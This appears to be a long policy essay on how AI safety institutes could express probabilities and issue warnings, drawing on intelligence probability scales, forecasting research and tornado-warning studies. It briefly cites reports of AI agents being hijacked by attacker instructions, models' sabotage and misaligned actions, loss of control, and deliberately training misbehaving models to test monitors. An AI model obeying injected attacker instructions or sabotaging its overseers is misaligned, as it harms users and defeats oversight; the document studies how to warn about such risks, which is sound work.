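Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of the main terms. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and kept five grades:

| Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
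| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The chart has a gap between 12% and 20%, so an analyst who thought a danger had a 15% chance would have had no term for it. Kent treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", but in a note to readers he explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four, slightly below the chart's figure for "probably not".

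He reserved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted analysts to use it without adjectives. He hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, which is close to what a warning does. But he saw that it would lose this effect if analysts also used it for many trivial matters.

Kent never got the agencies to adopt the chart. He called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. He conceded one good argument to them, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words. Wark's companion survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

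### The American and British scales

The US and UK governments now each have an official scale for the language of probability. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British one, called the probability yardstick, is in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American terms | Probability | British terms | Probability |
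|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
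| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar enough to cause confusion. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". Two safety institutes using different scales could therefore seem to disagree even if they tested the same model and reached the same probability. The British scale also deliberately leaves gaps between its terms, to avoid suggesting that analysts can tell 36% from 39%.

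The estimate on Model K describes the 5% chance of an attack on a hospital as "unlikely". This is an easy mistake to make, because the word is right in ordinary English but wrong on both scales. If a summary left out the number, an American official who knew the directive would think the chance was between 20% and 45%.

The lowest band matters most for warnings, and it is the least informative. British government planners work with far smaller probabilities than the yardstick can distinguish. The national security risk assessment generally includes a danger if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). On the yardstick, a danger at that threshold and one with a 5% chance are both a "remote chance", although the second is 5,000 times as likely. The American scale has no term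 for anything below 1%.

Analysts don't always use the scales either. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call, where nobody consults seven categories. Officials do get much of their information this way, and it is also when they are most likely to guess at what "likely" means.

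### Why likelihood and confidence belong in separate sentences

Likelihood is how probable an event is judged to be, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knew nothing about a foreign election between two candidates might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence.

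The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Suppose a tester writes, "We have high confidence that an attack on a hospital is unlikely." A hurried reader may remember "high" and "attack", or think that high confidence makes the attack even less likely. Senior officials complained about such sentences, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers. In 2013 a deputy director ordered that the President's Daily Brief state confidence and likelihood separately, and the directive extended the rule in 2015.

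The two judgements are still related. In the university paper's example, which uses invented countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this is moderate. It makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because someone with such poor evidence could not be almost certain.

At low probabilities, confidence tells the reader whether it is worth finding out more. Suppose that the 5% for Model K is an average of two possibilities. The estimators think there is a 90% chance that the lab's safeguards will hold, in which case the chance of an attack is only 1%. If the safeguards fail, it is 41%. (These numbers are invented.)

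> 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 41% = 5%

A good test of the safeguards would move the estimate to about 1% or about 41%, so the director should ask for one immediately. If the 5% came instead from a long record of similar attacks, another week of testing would hardly change it, and the director might as well decide now. Because the estimate is 5% in both cases, the director needs the statement about confidence to tell which one applies.

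The British guidance handles this well. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it, which is more useful than the rating itself. In the United States, the National Intelligence University found that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products, so the rating gave readers almost no information.

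### How readers understand the words

The best-known experiment on official probability words used climate change reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best guess of the probability the scientists meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

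One group saw only the sentences. A second could click to open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the panel's numerical range next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

The table of definitions helped very little:

| Term | Readers whose whole range fitted the definition, without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | 7.7% | 16.4% |
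| Unlikely | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, because a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85 to 95% would count as only partly right. But about half the readers in both groups gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%. Their answers generally tended towards the middle of the scale. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average.

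Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the sentence includes the numbers. When Budescu and others repeated the research in 24 countries, most readers still took "very likely" to mean around 70%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, adding numbers to the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Only a small minority had read those terms correctly without the numbers, so many people presumably still got them wrong.

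Budescu's volunteers were members of the public, and an official who sees the same scale every morning should do better. But a hospital manager or a lab executive is more like those volunteers than like a president's intelligence adviser. Anyone who writes for such readers should put the number beside the word instead of relying on a glossary at the back.

A reader who thinks "very unlikely" means 41% may still not overreact to a small danger, and another line of research suggests why. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. Some read that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and others that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. They then learned what the stock did and judged the adviser.

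People trusted the adviser who had given the number more than the one who had written "unlikely" when the stock rose after all, but less when it fell. For high probabilities, the choice between words and numbers made no difference. Collins and Mandel explain that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like advice to avoid the stock, whereas "a 20% chance" leaves that decision open. Their second experiment supported this explanation: people found that words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and the reverse for numbers.

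If this carries over to AI, a director who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may take it as advice to do nothing, even if the director overestimates the probability. An institute that wrote "unlikely" shortly before a real attack would probably also lose more trust than one that wrote "5%". Officials judging a threat may react differently from people judging an imaginary stock tip, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Collins and Mandel recommend that experts use numbers for forecasts and give their advice separately, with reasons, which closely fits the case for a separate warning product.

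### What rounding to a word loses

The British guidance avoids numerical probabilities because readers might think them more precise than they are. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision makes forecasts more accurate. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 people in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. They rounded each one to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much this worsened the Brier score.

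They tried several sets of bands. One set had seven, like the American scale. Another had three, to match low, moderate and high confidence, which some analysts use as if they were probabilities. Another had two, to match phrases such as "we assess", which tell a reader only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Average increase in error with seven bands | With three | With two |
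|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year. The percentage increases in their errors look large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. For everyone else, using the official scale raised errors by less than 1%. The serious losses come from writing "we assess" or "we have high confidence" without giving a probability.

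Warnings usually concern low probabilities, where the evidence on precision is more mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. That was true of the superforecasters. When they gave a probability below about 14%, rounding it to the middle of that band increased their error by 86% on average. For forecasters as a whole, rounding increased the average error by only 3.4%, and in the typical case the error fell slightly. With a logarithmic score, rounding made the whole group's forecasts in this band a little more accurate.

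Ordinary forecasters were too ready to say 1% or 0%. If a safety institute's testers have no record of scored forecasts, the institute should not expect a director to treat their 2% very differently from their 5%. The testers should still give numbers, because verbal estimates can't be scored, but a range such as "1 to 10%" would be more honest until they have a record.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the study provides little evidence about dangers several years away. The forecasters also gave their predictions as numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study didn't test predictions written in words.

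### Canadian analysts who used numbers

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts attached a numerical probability to most of their forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011. Experts then checked what had happened. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Always predicting that nothing would happen could not have achieved this, because the variation in the outcomes implies that the events occurred roughly 40% or 60% of the time.

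Their main fault was too little confidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple formula could correct this by pushing every forecast away from 50%:

> corrected probability = *f*^2.2 / (*f*^2.2 + (1 − *f*)^2.2)

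Here *f* is the analyst's probability. The correction cut the average gap between the forecasts and what happened from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. It also turns a 10% chance into 0.8%, which the researchers rounded to zero to fit the unit's scale. The correction is a clear improvement for an estimating office that wants to be right on average, but it could be a disaster for warning, because it would delete the entries a warning analyst most needs to see. An organisation that corrects its forecasts this way should keep the originals and exempt any danger whose consequences would be severe.

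The study also found that, even in a unit that favours numbers, about 16% of the forecasts had no probability because they relied on words such as "could" or "might". In about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, the analysts had described the event too loosely for anyone to say for certain whether it had happened.

Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. They accept that analysts find numbers harder to produce and that some readers misunderstand them. But training can reduce those problems, whereas words are inherently vague. Mandel co-authored three of these works, so they are not fully independent, though Budescu's and Friedman's results support a similar conclusion.

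According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. It added letters to show confidence in the sources, and later dropped the scheme. The sensible compromise is to use both a standard word and a number, so that Kent's poets have a word they can follow and everyone else can check the figure.

### Risk phrases in AI documents

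Labs and governments rarely follow either scale when they write about AI. Five documents from 2025 and 2026 show the range of their practice. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. That July, OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT Agent, an account of the model's tests and risks. In September CAISI, the American safety institute, compared models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with American ones, and in October Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. The Five Eyes statement followed in June 2026.

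| Document and phrase | Danger | Probability | Time span | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "do not have definitive evidence" | The model helps a novice cause severe biological harm | Unstated | Unstated | Proof is lacking, but by how much is unstated |
| Anthropic: "very low, but not completely negligible" | A model's misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe | A description without a figure | Unstated | Unstated |
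| *International AI Safety Report*: "warrants attention due to its high potential severity" | People lose control of AI, in the view of some experts | "Modest", without a figure | The next several years | Shown only as disagreement among experts |
| CAISI: "12 times more likely" | An agent built on DeepSeek's model obeys an attacker's instructions | A ratio without the rates | Unstated for real attacks | Unstated |
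| Five Eyes: "The timeline is not years, it is months" | Frontier models transform cyberattacks | Unstated | Months, without a number | Unstated |

The table covers only the phrases, and the documents they come from contain much more detail. But a busy official is likely to see the phrases in a summary or a news story, without that detail.

OpenAI's wording describes a standard of proof. A lab could lack definitive evidence of a danger whether it considered that danger 5% or 80% likely. OpenAI's actions were clearer than its wording, because it switched on its safeguards for high-risk models as a precaution. An outsider could infer that the company took the danger seriously, but not how likely it thought the danger was.

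Anthropic's phrase seems to belong in the lowest band of either scale. That band is too wide to help much with a catastrophe. A 1% chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance are both very low and not completely negligible, but a government would treat them very differently.

The *International AI Safety Report* handles disagreement better than Kent's board did in 1951. Kent's colleagues hid theirs behind a single phrase, whereas the report states that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. It could also have included a numerical estimate from each expert to show the spread, as forecasting panels do.

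CAISI's ratio would be correct if DeepSeek's model obeyed the attacker in 60% of tests and the American models in 5%, but also if the rates were 0.6% and 0.05%. A company choosing between models needs to know the actual rates. The Five Eyes agencies give a rough date but don't say how sure they are of it.

The word "could" is also ambiguous in AI reports. Kent noticed that intelligence analysts used it both for something that might happen and for something a country was able to do. "Model K could shut down a hospital" may be a tracking entry, meaning that the model managed something similar in a test, or an estimate, meaning that there is a real chance someone will use it that way. Testers can avoid the confusion by writing "was able to" for test results and giving a probability for estimates.

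### One phrase as an estimate and as a warning

Suppose a lab had to turn a phrase like OpenAI's into a full estimate. With invented numbers and an invented agent, it might read:

> There is a remote chance (about 2%) that, within a year of release, someone with no training in biology will use this agent to cause a fatal disease outbreak. Without the agent, we would put the chance at about 1%. We have low confidence in both figures. We tested the agent's answers to questions but have not watched novices use it in a laboratory.

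The estimate specifies the event and the period, so somebody can later check whether the event happened. It also gives the chance of the event without the agent. Official scales don't require this, but it matters a great deal for AI, because a reader who saw only the 2% might attribute all of it to the agent, when half the risk would exist without it.

The warning uses the same figures:

> To the Secretary of Health: On 20 May a lab will release an agent that may help untrained people cause a fatal outbreak. We think the chance of such an outbreak within a year will rise from about 1% to about 2%, though our evidence is weak. You can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order for dangerous sequences. They need ten days to prepare, so please decide by 10 May.

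The Secretary could not have learned about the DNA companies or the ten days from any probability word in the estimate. Those facts come from knowing who can reduce the danger and how long they need. An estimator could add them to the estimate, and the American directive encourages analysts to discuss opportunities for action, provided they do not let a preferred policy shape their judgement. But an estimate that includes a recipient, an action and a deadline is effectively a warning.

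### When "unlikely" is true

Even a perfect scale of probability words measures only likelihood, not severity. A 3% chance that a test server will fail tonight and a 3% chance that criminals will shut down a hospital get the same word, and an analyst would be correct to use it for both. Kent noted in a footnote to his essay that if something important has a 30% chance of being true, calling it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than the analyst intends. He recommended using more words. The Cuba estimate, issued two years before the essay by the office he led, shows what can happen when a reassuring judgement takes up most of the space.

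In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British risk planners add a second dimension to likelihood. They convert the likelihood of each danger into a score from 1 to 5 and plot the danger on a matrix. For malicious risks such as cyberattacks, they use the yardstick to combine the attackers' intent and ability with the target's weaknesses. They assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", so that severe events are considered even when they are improbable. This would keep the hospital attack from being overlooked in favour of the more likely break-ins. It doesn't settle how low a probability is worth acting on, which depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

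None of these experiments measured whether an official took the right action. Budescu's volunteers interpreted sentences, and Collins and Mandel's volunteers judged an adviser. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that numbers improve an estimate, but only suggestive evidence that a separate warning prompts more action. They provide no evidence that different people must write the estimate and the warning.

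A safety institute could test whether a warning prompts more action than an estimate alone. It could write to 200 hospitals that share an ordinary software weakness nobody is yet exploiting. Half would receive an estimate of the danger, with a probability and a confidence rating. The other half would receive a warning with the same figures, an action and a deadline. After two weeks, the institute would count how many hospitals in each group had fixed the weakness, then send the warning to the group that had received only the estimate. If 50 of the 100 warned hospitals had acted, compared with 30 of the other 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such trials.

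## What false alarms cost and where the threshold should lie

If that trial showed that warnings prompted more hospitals to act, the safety institute would still have to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a warning. That depends on what a precaution costs, how much harm it prevents, and whether people who act on a false alarm ignore the next one. Weather forecasters have studied these questions more than anyone, because they issue many warnings and soon learn which were right.

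### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and would prevent a share *e* of the loss. Without the precaution, the average loss is *pL*. With it, the average cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, which is lower when

> *p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Forecasters use a simpler version, in which the precaution prevents the whole loss. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses it to defend the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $60 in total, while a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false without his being wrong to raise them.

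Suppose that criminals might use a new AI model to black out a large region, which would cost $10 billion. All the numbers in this example are invented. The government could spend $20 million helping power companies fix their weaknesses, or it could get the lab to pause the release, which would cost $2 billion. Assume that either step would prevent 40% of the loss.

> fixing weaknesses: $20 million / (0.4 × $10 billion) = 0.5%
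>
> pausing the release: $2 billion / (0.4 × $10 billion) = 50%

If the estimators put the chance of a blackout at 2%, either step would save $80 million on average. The government should therefore help the power companies, which would cost $20 million, but let the release go ahead, because holding it back would cost $2 billion.

A pause might well prevent more than 40% of the loss, but even if it prevented 90%, its threshold would fall only to about 22%, still far above 2%. The steps also affect each other. Once the power companies have cut the possible loss to $6 billion, the threshold for a pause that prevents 40% of the remainder rises to 83%.

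Both decisions use the same estimate. Their thresholds differ because the consequences of being wrong differ, and officials and power companies know those consequences better than the testers do. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each precaution, but a much weaker reason to have separate analysts. A warning unit would still have to give the official a probability, and if it raised the estimators' figure just to get attention, the official might pause a release that should have gone ahead.

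Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a warning without a probability implicitly assumes what the recipient's precautions cost and how many false alarms the recipient will tolerate. For example, the 3% threshold suggested earlier for attacks on hospitals makes sense only if the precaution costs about 3% of the loss it would prevent.

A monitor still needs a threshold for sending any warning. This should be the probability at which the cheapest useful precaution available to anyone becomes worthwhile, which is 0.5% in the blackout example. The warning can then list the more expensive options and the probability at which each becomes worthwhile.

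### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose testers check 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. If their test detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms and 9 correct ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
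| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

> share of alarms that are true = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

The test's false-alarm *rate*, the share of harmless models that set it off, is 5%. Its false-alarm *ratio*, the share of alarms that are false, is about 85%. The ratio is so much higher because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true.

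The test is worth keeping even though 85% of its alarms are false. Suppose that each dangerous model would cause the $10 billion blackout. A model that sets off the alarm then has a 15% chance of causing one, well above the 0.5% threshold for helping the power companies. A model that passes has a chance of about 0.1%, so the government can save its $20 million. Without the test, every model would have a 1% chance, which is also above the threshold, so the government would have to pay for the precaution 1,000 times.

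To make the alarms more credible, the testers should focus on reducing false alarms. Detecting all ten dangerous models would raise the share of true alarms only from 15% to 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. The testers could also give each model that sets off the alarm a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first, 77% of the models that set off the alarm both times would be dangerous. However, using both tests would miss about two of the ten dangerous models instead of one.

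Errors are unlikely to be independent if the same people read the same logs with the same assumptions. A second team using different methods could make the errors more independent, which is a better reason to have separate staff than wanting a lower threshold.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study tasks such as reading radar screens, distinguishes between how well a monitor can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm. A monitor that requires less evidence catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms, and its ability to tell them apart is no better.

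If a new warning unit catches nine dangers where the old office caught six, it may have better analysts, or it may simply send more warnings. Evaluators can't tell which without counting its false alarms.

The cost-loss rule also minimises the average loss, while a government may care more about avoiding a ruinous one. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compared the two aims for a hazard that strikes about one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. To minimise average losses, a forecaster of a given skill should accept false alarms on 8% of harmless days and would catch just under half of the real events. To limit losses in an unusually bad month, the same forecaster should accept false alarms on 23% of harmless days and would catch about three-quarters of the events. The gap between the two aims widens as the hazard becomes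 rarer. This supports a lower warning threshold for the gravest AI dangers than the cost-loss rule would give.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

The rule so far assumes that people always act on a warning, but repeated false alarms might make them less likely to act. Nautilus interviewed a resident of Carnation, Washington, who had heard so many false alarms from the town's warning siren that she would now wait to find out whether the next alarm was real.

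If false alarms make people less willing to act, a warner may do better to send fewer. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. At a threshold of 10%, only 10% of people obey, and at 90%, 90% do. They also assumed at first that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When the precaution is very cheap and prevents the whole loss, their model implies that

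> share of harm prevented = *t* × (1 − *t*²)

Here *t* is the threshold, the first factor is the share of people who obey, and the second is the share of the harm that comes after a warning. A threshold of 10% prevents only about 10% of the harm because hardly anyone obeys. The best threshold is 58%, which prevents 38% of the harm. Roulston and Smith noted that this is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office then used for its early warnings of severe weather.

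This result should not persuade an AI monitor to wait for a 58% chance of disaster before issuing a warning. Forecasts for rare events hardly ever reach high probabilities, so a high threshold would produce almost no warnings. When Roulston and Smith allowed for this and assumed that users had very little tolerance for false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%. They also chose their model of how false alarms affect obedience to warnings for its simplicity, and said that researchers understood this effect poorly.

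LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the link directly. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Most also got advice from a computer program. The cost-loss rule says to salt when the chance of freezing is at least 20%, but the researchers set the program to advise salting at 10, 20, 30 or 40% for different players. Half of the advised players also saw the probability itself. The results for the 354 students they analysed were:

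| Program advised salting at | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

A compliance score of 1 means that players' decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of players who received none. The program that advised salting almost every night earned the least trust and led to the worst decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first controlled experimental evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was only moderate. Reducing false alarms to very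 few did not help either. At 40%, the program missed most of the freezes, and players largely ignored its advice.

Showing the probability helped more than changing the threshold. Among players who got advice without a probability, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or cost. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold made players more likely to follow the advice and cut their average expected cost from $1,050 to $991, which closed nearly half the gap to perfect play.

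A probability alone may not be enough to get people to act when the danger is unlikely. In an earlier version of the game, players who saw only a temperature salted more often than players who also saw a 17 to 23% chance of freezing, even though salting was worth the cost at those odds. Players who got both advice and a probability did better overall, but they still gambled about as often as players who got neither. This gives some support for including an explicit recommendation in a warning alongside the estimate, though the recommendation may not always work.

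The experiment has limits as a guide to AI warnings. The players were students who risked imaginary money for small prizes, and they received dozens of alarms, whereas an official might receive three warnings about AI in a year. Between 53 and 68% of the game's alarms were false, so the experiment did not test a false-alarm rate as high as 85%.

Studies of tornado warnings come closer to that figure, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29% higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. This is worrying, but casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings.

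In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area about what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher cut the odds of acting by about 18%. Yet respondents' ratings of how common false alarms were did not reliably match their county's record, and almost two-thirds chose 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency. If people had stopped acting because they had noticed the false alarms, their ratings should have matched the record more closely. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

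A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people reported more relief and gratitude but no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, although 38% said they would second-guess it.

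People may not do what they say they will, and almost every county in the study had a high ratio, which makes differences hard to detect. The evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes reduce action, but not so much that a warner should put avoiding them above everything else. How people understand a false alarm probably matters too. Of Trainor's respondents, 41% thought of it as a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% as a warning with no good reason behind it. An AI monitor that published the evidence for each warning, and later explained why nothing had happened, would give officials less reason to take the second view.

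American forecasters have tried to reduce false alarms since 2011, when tornadoes killed hundreds of people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that nearly 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, and a forecaster there was sure the false alarms had led to deaths. Lim and colleagues note that the national false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice.

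### Watches and warnings

Weather services grade their messages rather than rely on a single threshold. They issue a tornado *watch* when conditions over a wide area favour tornadoes in the next few hours, and a *warning* when a tornado is forming or already there. People should take shelter immediately after a warning. A watch requires less evidence because people only need to follow the news and know where to shelter.

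This arrangement also separates staff, though not in the way that advocates of a warning unit propose. A national office, the Storm Prediction Center, issues the watches, and local offices, whose forecasters follow each storm on radar, issue the warnings (Simmons and Sutter, 2011, *Tornado Warnings*). The people who track the danger therefore give the most urgent warning, which makes sense when they have only minutes to do so.

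A safety institute could grade its messages about the blackout in a similar way:

| Message | Probability of a blackout | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.5% | Nothing beyond normal testing |
| Watch | 0.5 to 83% | Power companies fix their weaknesses |
| Warning | Above 83% | The lab also pauses the release |

Each grade begins where a further precaution becomes worth its cost. The warning starts at 83%, not 50%, because the power companies' repairs would already have cut the possible loss to $6 billion. IST's warning levels are not tied to precautions in this way. For a danger that could cost $1 trillion instead, the same two steps would put the threshold for a pause at about 0.8%, so a warning would have to go out while the danger was still very unlikely.

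Adding more grades of warning does not always help. *Tornadoes Without Warning* describes a survey of 287 people in Knox County after a storm for which forecasters had issued a severe thunderstorm warning with a "tornado possible" tag. The tag seemed to have little effect on how people saw the risk of a tornado. More of them had received the thunderstorm warning than the tornado watch, probably because a separate tag for destructive damage had triggered an alert on their phones. A new label is unlikely to help unless it reaches people and comes with different instructions.

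### Where the rule runs into trouble with AI

People disagree about *L* for AI by factors of thousands, whereas weather forecasters can usually agree on roughly what a storm would cost. If the worst a model could cause is a blackout, a $2 billion pause is worthwhile only above a 50% probability. If the model might cause $10 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss will get a threshold of zero for every precaution that might reduce the risk, so the rule can't help them choose between precautions.

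The person who pays for a precaution is often not the one who would suffer the loss. Suppose that the lab would have to pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion in damage. For its own accounts, the threshold for a pause would be

> $2 billion / (0.4 × $1 billion) = 500%

No probability is that high, so the lab would never choose to pause, even if a blackout were certain. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the lab set the threshold for expensive precautions, whoever makes the estimate.

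Experts also disagree about *p*, but their disagreement affects a decision only when a threshold falls within the range of their estimates. If their estimates of the probability of a blackout range from 1% to 20%, for example, all of them imply that the government should help the power companies and should not seek a pause. An official could therefore ask the experts whether they think the probability is above or below a particular threshold, which is easier for them to judge than an exact figure.

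AI warnings also have too short a record to show how accurate they are. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, so forecasters can measure how many they miss and how many of their warnings are false. AI testers can estimate their false-alarm rate by running a test on models that millions of people have used without serious harm. But they need dangerous models to estimate how many dangers the test would miss. They can deliberately train models to misbehave, but nobody knows how closely those would resemble a model that became dangerous by accident.

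Finally, a model's abilities can jump between tests, so the last estimate may be out of date. One remedy is to account for the chance of a jump when estimating the probability of harm. Suppose the current model has a 0.2% chance of causing a blackout, and the lab will release the next version before anyone tests it. There is a 10% chance that the next version will be much more capable, which would raise the chance of a blackout to 10%.

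> 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.2%

The first figure is below the threshold for helping the power companies and the second is above it, so the government should start helping them before any test shows that the danger has grown. A tracker that reports only the latest result would not prompt the government to act that early.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

The cost-loss rule needs a probability and a loss, so it cannot set a threshold for a danger nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central difficulty in analysing frontier AI risks. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. They also warn of the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record, which the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem.

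They propose to move dangers from the third group to the second by writing detailed scenarios. They base this on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. One version describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, time and wind direction. For AI, one group would write such scenarios, and underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. An agency would add these figures to those for known dangers, publish the result and start again with a new scenario.

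Carpenter and colleagues use a simple model to show what an analyst misses by not speculating. If an imagined catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, and the analyst takes account of only a share π of such risks, then

> yearly loss left out = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

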